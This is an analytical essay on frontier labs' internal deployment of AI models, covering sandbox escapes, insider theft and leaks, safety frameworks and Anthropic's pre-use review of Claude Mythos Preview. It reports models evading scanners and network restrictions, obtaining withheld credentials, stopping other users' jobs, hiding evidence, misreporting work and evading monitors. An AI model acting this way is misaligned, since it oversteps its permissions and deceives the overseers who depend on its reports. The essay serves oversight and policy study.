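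It is hard to decide in advance how to contain a model whose abilities nobody has measured. OpenAI says its old sandbox balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, but the prototype turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Having the strongest available model attack the sandbox helps, but that model also needs a secure place to run. A lab can instead use a model it already understands to attack the sandbox before running a newer one there, though a much more capable model may find weaknesses that the older one missed.

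A lab can also test in stages. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. If each agent independently had a 4% chance of turning to an improvised message board, the chance that at least one agent in a trial of 100 would do so is about 98% (1 − 0.96^100), and staff could read all 100 transcripts before adding more agents. The true chance could be lower, because the agents partly followed each other and would find fewer messages in a small trial. Starting small would still limit the damage. It would also combine precaution with learning, since the lab would fix containment first and then adjust the size of the test to what staff observe.

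The tests were also unusually likely to provoke misbehavior, because they asked models to hack, gave them very large amounts of time to reason, and included tasks that may have had no solution. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves while helping an employee with ordinary code. OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which should help both in tests and in everyday work. The message board and the September escape both began in training, so some controls must be ready even before testing.

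Keeping a dangerous model inside the company does not remove these risks, though some people in the industry now favour it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate at both labs about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a lab used its strongest models only internally, its own controls would be the main protection for outsiders such as Hugging Face.

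## Misuse by insiders and leaks from the labs

Employees can misuse a model or steal secrets, and outsiders can break into a lab's systems. Companies had dishonest staff and intruders long before they had AI agents, so most of the controls that would have helped in the known cases already existed. The argument that a lab must learn from using its models before it can write controls is therefore weakest for these threats.

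### Changes to Grok's instructions

For a brief period in February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help (Fortune, 2025). According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), users found the instruction because Grok could display its chain of thought, which repeated it. xAI then removed the instruction.

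In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt that Grok uses on X, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. This time xAI said it had a review process for such changes and someone had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to The Decoder. Two months later, members of Congress were still asking xAI which of these checks it had put in place, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office.

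Both explanations rest on xAI's word. If they are accurate, xAI lacked a technical block on changes that a second person had not approved. Software teams have used such blocks for years, and after February xAI had a specific reason to add one. Its review process seems to have been a written rule that one employee could get around.

### Stolen and exposed secrets

Google had many more controls when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, stole trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists guards, cameras, badge readers, logs of file transfers, software that monitored data leaving the network, and limits on who could open sensitive files. Ding's job gave him access to the files, so those limits did not stop him. He allegedly copied their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account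 between May 2022 and May 2023.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding. According to the indictment, he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads or the Chinese start-up he was running. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its investigators searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

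A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

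The secrets concerned Google's chips, networking hardware and data-centre software. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, does not list model weights among them.

This case is less straightforward than xAI's, because Google had written most of the right controls beforehand, but they failed for over a year. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, which suggests that a skilled thief could have done much worse. Google might have found the gap by asking a trusted employee to try to smuggle out a marked document. This kind of check belongs to the precaution-first order and does not require a new model.

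A more recent case at OpenAI is still only an allegation. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested one of the company's engineers on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account, in which OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone installed it. Prosecutors say the engineer, who was not authorised to enter the room, went in a few days later and appeared to look behind the television.

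The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI dismissed the engineer. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the prosecutors are right, the room was officially off limits but could still be entered. Labs could guard against this with locks and searches for listening devices, which long predate AI.

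Anthropic accidentally exposed confidential information twice in March 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at frontier labs, reports that a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, according to the technology vendor Digital Applied, which warned that attackers could use the code to design traps for such agents. The code runs the agent's tools and commands but does not include the underlying model's weights. Anthropic needed two rules to prevent these leaks, keeping drafts private by default and checking the contents of each software release, and it could have written both before it trained Mythos Preview.

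### Outsiders in a lab's systems

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched a limited release to cybersecurity partners. Anthropic had ruled out general availability because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* traces the breach to access that Anthropic had given an outside contractor. Tom's Hardware adds that the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, a pattern it had learned from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI.

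Neither account describes a theft of weights. The group reportedly asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would probably have missed this, but a check on who made each request would not depend on its content. Security engineers knew well before 2026 that an address outsiders can guess provides no protection.

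In the other intrusion, at Anthropic in October, the AI agents did what their operators wanted. Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, said its agents entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

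Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of data from its IT, sales and personnel systems, but said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its programme for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

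Anthropic could not have listed the flaws in advance, because they were in software it did not write. It could still have assumed that one of these outside programs would eventually fail, and limited what each could read. It had similarly kept its weights in separate, better-protected systems. That separation seems to have held, although Cathedral's agents may not have tried hard to get past it.

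### Controls older than AI

OpenAI's staff could hardly have predicted that an agent would split an authentication token in two to get past a scanner. It is much easier to foresee that an employee might change a setting without permission, or that someone might gain unauthorized access to a contractor's account. Labs can guard against these risks without first studying how insiders would misuse their access, just as banks require two people to open a vault.

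These controls also do not depend much on how a new model behaves, so a lab can set most of them up before the model exists. Experience is still useful for the details:

| Control | What a lab can settle beforehand | What it may have to learn from use |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Who may use each version of a model, and who may copy its weights | Which teams need a reduced-safeguard model |
| Two-person approval | Which changes the system blocks until a second person agrees | How quickly approvals must come |
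| Logging | A full record that users cannot edit | Which patterns suggest misuse |
| Separation | No route from office software to the weights | Which links between systems people need |

Misuse detection is the hardest item to prepare. An employee who asks an internal model to write an exploit may be committing a crime or doing their job. A lab probably has to observe a good deal of ordinary use before its software can distinguish the two, so the learning-first argument still has some merit here.

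Access limits also matter because the learning-first case relies on staff being a small, known group. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal or misuse a model. If 2,000 employees can use it, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2,000). If only 20 can, the chance is about 2%. Vetting lowers these figures, but not to zero. Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are especially hard to catch, and quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than it had yet achieved.

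A second approver makes theft harder because the thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. But colleagues do favours for each other, as the one who scanned Ding's badge seems to have done, and an approver who agrees to everything adds little protection.

A lab also has to know which models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that labs run many versions they never intend to release. Some lack safeguards, and researchers have trained others to misbehave to study the behaviour. The essay warns that a lab may never assess the risk of some versions, particularly those used only by a small team. It recommends a full inventory, with an automatic process for deciding which versions need closer testing. Without an inventory, a security team could protect the main model well and leave a more dangerous version open to anyone on the research network.

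### Rules that do not fit the work

Staff tend to work around rules that get in their way. If a researcher has to wait two days for permission to use a model that doesn't refuse requests, a colleague who already has permission may lend them an account, and the log will then record the wrong person. A rule that looks stricter can therefore make the lab less safe. According to xAI, the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February was trying to help, and someone in that position may see a review as an obstacle.

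*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for much stronger security, but argues that designing the strongest possible system without regard to the people who must work in it will lead to further inaction. It says labs should survey their staff before they tighten the rules.

This is a good reason to test controls on staff, but a weaker reason to start using a new model early. A lab can test an approval process on the model its staff already use, find out where they get stuck, and fix the process before the next model arrives. The new model may still change the work. If agents run overnight and send hundreds of requests for approval, a process designed for a few requests a day will break down as tired reviewers start approving everything. The lab would then have to revise the process, but it could begin with too few permissions and add more.

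### What the public does not hear about

None of these cases involves an employee using an unreleased model to harm someone, and no lab appears to have publicly confirmed such a case. The Grok case is perhaps the closest, but Grok was already a public product. Delaney and colleagues quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* as saying that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

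The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such misuse does not happen. Other incidents became public because users noticed the changes to Grok, prosecutors disclosed the Ding case, and Cathedral reported its own intrusion. If an employee secretly used an internal model to write malicious software, there would probably be no customer to complain, and the victim might never learn where the software came from. The lab might not notice either. Google kept extensive logs and still took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads.

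A lab that discovered misuse could dismiss the employee without disclosing it, because publicity would embarrass the lab and the details could help another dishonest employee. A lack of public reports therefore does not show whether misuse is rare or common, though most employees have little reason to risk their jobs and a criminal charge. A better estimate would require the labs' own records of who used which model and for what, and a lab that did not keep those records from the first day of use cannot recreate them later.

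## What company safety frameworks require before internal use

A frontier lab's safety framework sets out how the company will judge whether a model has become too dangerous for the protections around it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the think tank GovAI. The frameworks deal mostly with training and public release, but some of their rules also apply when a company's own staff start using a model.

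### If-then commitments

The early frameworks relied on if-then commitments. A lab names a capability threshold in advance, along with the safeguards a model at that level will need. It then tests its models during development, and if one reaches the threshold, the lab delays further training or use until the safeguards are in place. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Such a model would require stricter protection against misuse and against theft of its weights.

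This is precaution-first in form, because the work must wait until the missing safeguard is in place. But the lab still has to learn as it goes. Somebody must decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the tests are often inconclusive. The lab also revises its thresholds and safeguards as it gains experience, which is hard to avoid when writing rules for models that don't exist yet. Being able to revise the rules is also a weakness, because a lab can drop a rule just as it becomes burdensome.

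### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

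Each level had two sets of measures. Containment measures, mostly security for the weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, which Anthropic labelled "Required for internal/external use", had to be ready before anyone used it. From the start, Anthropic listed misuse by employees among the risks of deployment, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks of merely possessing a model.

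Anthropic promised to keep logs of all internal use of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and to monitor those logs for harmful requests and for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. Both labs could have applied this kind of monitoring to the tests that went wrong in 2026.

Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

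#### How the early warning was meant to work

A lab that tests a model only periodically may train it past a threshold between two tests. Anthropic planned for this with a safety buffer measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Its tests would give a warning when a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, and it would repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold.

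If the warning comes at 1 unit and the danger at 6, a model that just passes a test at slightly under 1 unit will have reached slightly under 4 by the next test. It then fails that test, and Anthropic can stop with about a third of the distance to the danger point remaining.

Anthropic's (2026) running record of changes to the policy lists where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict abilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

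The second version, in October 2024, therefore dropped the fixed buffer and the prespecified tests. It also loosened the rule for staff use, requiring only a combination of access controls and monitoring, while systems open to the public still had to withstand intensive attacks by expert testers. The distinction is reasonable because a lab knows who its employees are, but it made internal safety depend on the quality of the monitoring.

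### What version 2.2 asked for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to keep the if-then form. Each capability threshold determined when protections had to improve, and its "Required Safeguards" determined how. The standards for safe use covered "internal users (i.e., our employees)".

One threshold concerned the work staff give to internal models. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. A higher threshold, for models that dramatically sped up AI progress, would require at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights.

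Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 on this basis, without having established that any model needed them. Uncertainty therefore led to more caution, as it should under a precaution-first policy.

If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use, delete the weights if it could not secure them, and pause training of any model at least as capable.

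In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of outside users. That may be true of biological weapons, but the change leaves a gap in a policy for internal use, where employees are the users.

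### Why Anthropic gave up preset safeguards

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. It still thought the old one had worked in part, because having to meet a standard had pushed it to build better filters for requests about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic stopped promising preset safeguards at higher levels, and gave several reasons for the change.

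Anthropic called the first a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

The threshold for automated research had the same problem. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company had already begun writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models to avoid relying on that judgement alone. The new policy removed the threshold two weeks after the announcement.

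Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weak reason for dropping a safeguard, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already said to assume that it had. Anthropic's complaint was mostly that ambiguous results would not persuade governments and rival companies to act, as it had hoped a clearly crossed threshold would.

The stronger reasons concern feasibility and competition. Anthropic cites the American research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND describes this standard as "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that if the company paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the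 best models.

This argument works only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that impartially. Events since then suggest that a pause is less ruinous than Anthropic feared. OpenAI halted some of its training twice between July and October 2026 and remained a leading lab. But those pauses lasted weeks, and building defences against a hostile state could take years.

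Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also justified the change by arguing that the old rules encouraged self-deception. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a very expensive safeguard or a halt, the people who decide have a motive to find that it hasn't. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment in which the lab itself judges whether the condition has been met. Having an outside evaluator decide would also solve it, without removing the safeguard or halt.

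### Risk reports and a roadmap

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. Much of the detail in the industry recommendations concerns internal use. For example, if a model could sabotage the development of its successors, the lab should make a strong argument that the model will not do so. Anthropic expects this to involve restricting what the model can access, reviewing its code and monitoring its behaviour. At the highest level, controls should bind every employee, including the chief executive. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

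It does commit to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections for weapons risks. For the rest, it relies mainly on two kinds of document.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report sets out the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place, the risk that remains and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it.

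The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on. One is an "eyes on everything" system, which would collect records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The goals are not binding. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company finished a system for attacking its own weapons filters three months early and moved the deadline for one stage of a security project from May to September. Anthropic also tried a routine check of its training data against its published principles for Claude, but stopped running it routinely after finding that it caught nothing other reviews had missed. A lab should be able to drop a useless check, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a check finds nothing because there is nothing to find or because it is bad at finding problems.

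#### Approval first, audit later

Under the roadmap, Anthropic would also complete an alignment audit, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before releasing a significantly more capable model to the public. For an internal model that posed notable new risks, it would complete the audit "within a reasonable period of time" after staff began using it. The Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will) allow a temporary internal deployment" in the meantime, as long as the audit follows and the officer then gives a second approval.

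This makes learning-first deployment a rule, because work goes ahead even if a control is not ready. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, five days before it opened Mythos Preview to staff, so the 24-hour review it held for that model went beyond what the goal required. Anthropic retired the goal in October while considering which alignment goals were most effective.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, follows the same order. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff can keep using the model during that time. The next risk report must also discuss whether past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

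| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security for the next level comes first | Pauses if the model needs security that is not ready | Continues, with exceptions that depend on rivals |
| Internal use | Needs the level's deployment measures | Needs the level's standard, adapted for trusted users | Analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly higher risk |
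| Release | Expert attackers must fail to get catastrophic help | Needs the level's standard | Keeps current weapons safeguards, and publishes an analysis of any significantly stronger model |
| If a safeguard is not ready | Pause or delay | Equivalent interim measures, or withdrawal | Report the gap |

The exceptions for training apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads the field, it will delay such a model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close rivals have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. It promises no delay if a close rival has weaker protections, which is the most likely situation. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

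### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He objects most to the loss of a "pre-deployment gate mechanism", without which, he writes, "You can just release things."

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant decisions about development and deployment, but no longer has a list of conditions that a model must meet. Instead, Anthropic asks for a strong argument and decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz points out that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it, and asks whether anyone would trust every other lab to judge its own arguments.

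Anthropic's own rules allowed it to change the policy, and its promise to pause had technically been conditional for some time. The first version allowed amendments with the board's approval, although Anthropic expected most of them to be incremental. It also let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

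The critics still have a good case, because Anthropic presented the promise as more than that. A footnote in the first policy also rejected the reasoning the company later adopted. Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to," and explained that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. Anyone who joined or supported the company because of that position has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

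Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the risk reports' coverage of internal models, which no other lab's reports covered in such a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic assesses its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

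Mowshowitz attributes an argument for reports that cannot block anything to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. If a bad finding does not automatically stop a launch, the people writing the report have less reason to soften it. The reports do seem fairly candid. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report discusses two internal models and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. But readers learned about those agents after the risk had been taken, so candor mostly helps prevent later mistakes.

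### Mythos Preview and the first risk report

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and its first risk report, and gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic later confirmed that the strongest model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6 and that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable. The report therefore did not cover the company's most capable model.

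Whether it should have been there depends on Anthropic's promise to cover any internal model that it determined could add "significant risks" to those of its public models. At a minimum, this would include any model it was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic held the 24-hour review because early signs in training suggested very strong abilities and it worried that the model might damage internal systems. In April it concluded that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

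Anthropic can still probably defend the omission on the wording alone. The review had gone well, and a suspicion does not amount to a determination. A very low risk may also not count as "significant" even if it has grown. The public record doesn't show whether the report came out before or after staff got access that day.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after determining that the policy covered it. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* examines whether this was late. If Anthropic made the determination on the first day of use, it missed the deadline by almost two weeks. If it did so after 8 March, it was on time, and if it never did, no deadline applied.

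The policy does not specify when the determination must be made, which the post's author calls a potential "get-out-of-jail-free card". The author finds the case for a breach unclear, and thinks Anthropic more likely broke a separate rule, which required a discussion as soon as it publicly deployed a significantly stronger model. Some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, but Anthropic had not defined public deployment. One commenter thought the term naturally meant access for ordinary members of the public, who never got it. Another was frustrated by what they saw as a pattern of Anthropic implying a commitment and then retreating to its exact words.

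None of the comments on the post is marked as a reply from Anthropic. The company has since changed the relevant rule, though it did not present the change as a response. Under version 3.4, a risk report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this makes it easier to be thorough, because report authors don't have to add very recent events at short notice. The new rule would also have settled the February case in Anthropic's favour, since a report published on 24 February could have used a coverage date in late January and left out any model that staff started using after that.

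Version 3.4 still sets no deadline for Anthropic's determination, and the 30 days still run from when Anthropic makes it. The simplest fix, which the post favours, is to require the determination before internal use begins. The officer who approves the use could record in a sentence or two whether the model is likely to add significant risk, and why. This would cause little delay and would prevent a lab from putting off its duty by delaying the determination. The record would also show later readers what the company believed at the time.

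The old policy, version 2.2, might not have handled the case much better. It required Anthropic to assess a notably more capable model before concluding that its current safeguards were enough, and the standards covered employees. Read strictly, this meant staff would have had to wait for the assessment before using the model. But the policy also allowed about a month for testing and did not clearly prohibit using the model in the meantime.

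### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, keeps more of the if-then form. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, while one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

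The difference matters most for models that help with AI research. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework then requires strong security, which mainly guards against theft. It does not require OpenAI to show beforehand that the model will behave well on the company's own systems. At Critical, where a model could improve itself with little human help, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

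OpenAI's Critical rule contributed to the first training pause in July 2026. The High rule offers less protection before release. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a check tied to a public launch would not have applied to it. The framework also covers important agents that only staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones, but the Hugging Face harm happened during testing.

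OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI therefore shares Anthropic's worry about rivals, although it has kept its preset thresholds.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Its review of whether the risks are acceptable applied only to public launches until September 2025, when the third version extended it to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical levels for AI research capabilities. Google DeepMind must make a safety case before such use begins.

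On paper, this is closer to a gate on internal use than anything in Anthropic's version 3.4 or OpenAI's rule for High models. But it applies only to large-scale use, and only after a model has reached the relevant level. A small pilot could go ahead without it, even if its few users gave their agents access to the code that trains the next model.

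## Short reviews and staged access inside a company

A lab can also combine the two approaches by checking a new model briefly, letting staff start using it, and widening their access while monitoring what happens. The check is a small precaution-first step, and most of what follows is learning-first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and its published account includes what the check missed.

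### The 24-hour review

Anthropic opened the first early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. For 24 hours before the internal opening, it let only a small testing group use the model and kept it out of agent tools such as Claude Code.

During that day, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included:

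- an automated audit, in which another AI model put Mythos Preview through simulated situations, and a second audit with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed
- tests of whether it could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing any reasoning down
- a replay of a week of real requests that employees had made to coding agents, with monitoring software reading the results
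- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

The review found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it received a malicious system prompt and told the user about it instead of acting on it.

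Other findings suggested that the model would be harder to monitor, which was a concern because Anthropic was about to rely on monitoring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also reason more without writing its reasoning down, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan something its overseers never read. And it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged that people could still detect this in transcripts, though less easily than before. The team recommended going ahead.

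*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls the review an important detail that others overlooked. The review matters because it controlled whether staff could use the model, whereas most published safety checks concern public release.

### What the review missed

The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says that when it first gave the early versions to staff, it did not know how much risk they posed, and that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

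It attributes the miss mainly to too little testing of long agent sessions. The automated auditor has difficulty simulating a very long session convincingly, and the worst behaviour is rare, so testers need many transcripts to see it. A small group also cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures. It later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to fix technical problems in advance.

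A day of testing can easily miss rare behaviours. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need about three divided by its rate in tries. Suppose 20 testers each run agents that produce 1,500 completions in a day, for a total of 30,000. A completion is one output from the model, and a long agent session can contain hundreds. If nobody sees the behaviour, the testers can be fairly confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.01% of completions of that kind. Ruling out a rate of 0.0002% would take 1.5 million completions, or 50 days of work by the same group. A longer window would help most if the lab used it to run more sessions, and to make them longer and more varied.

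Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled and succeeded in about 0.01%, each time to complete its task. Anthropic says its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar cheating before it opened the model to internal use, but that it was unclear whether this would carry over to real work. A review can respond to such doubt by setting a condition, such as keeping the model's agents off the internet until testers have run enough long sessions to find out.

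### What monitored use found

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In some, the model searched for and obtained login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. It once published an employee's technical material on a public site against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one test job, it stopped everyone else's similar jobs, despite a warning to be careful. In rare cases it appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden, took it anyway and tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, and found no sign of a separate hidden aim.

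The company also gave upper limits on how often its monitoring software had found certain behaviour. The last column applies these limits to an assumed 10 million completions:

| Behaviour | Share of monitored completions | Most that the software would find in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Less than 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Starting another agent with more permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% | 1,000 |
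| Clear dishonesty | Less than 0.0002% | 20 |
| Transferring data without authorisation | Less than 0.0002% | 20 |

A rate per completion can make a problem seem rarer than it is for the people using the model. If a typical session contains 200 completions, 10 million completions make up 50,000 sessions. A thousand attempts to get around a restriction, each in a different session, would then affect 2% of sessions. An employee who ran five sessions a day would encounter one such attempt about every two weeks.

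These figures also cover only what the software monitored and recognised. Anthropic says the attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed, but the software is most likely to miss subtle attempts.

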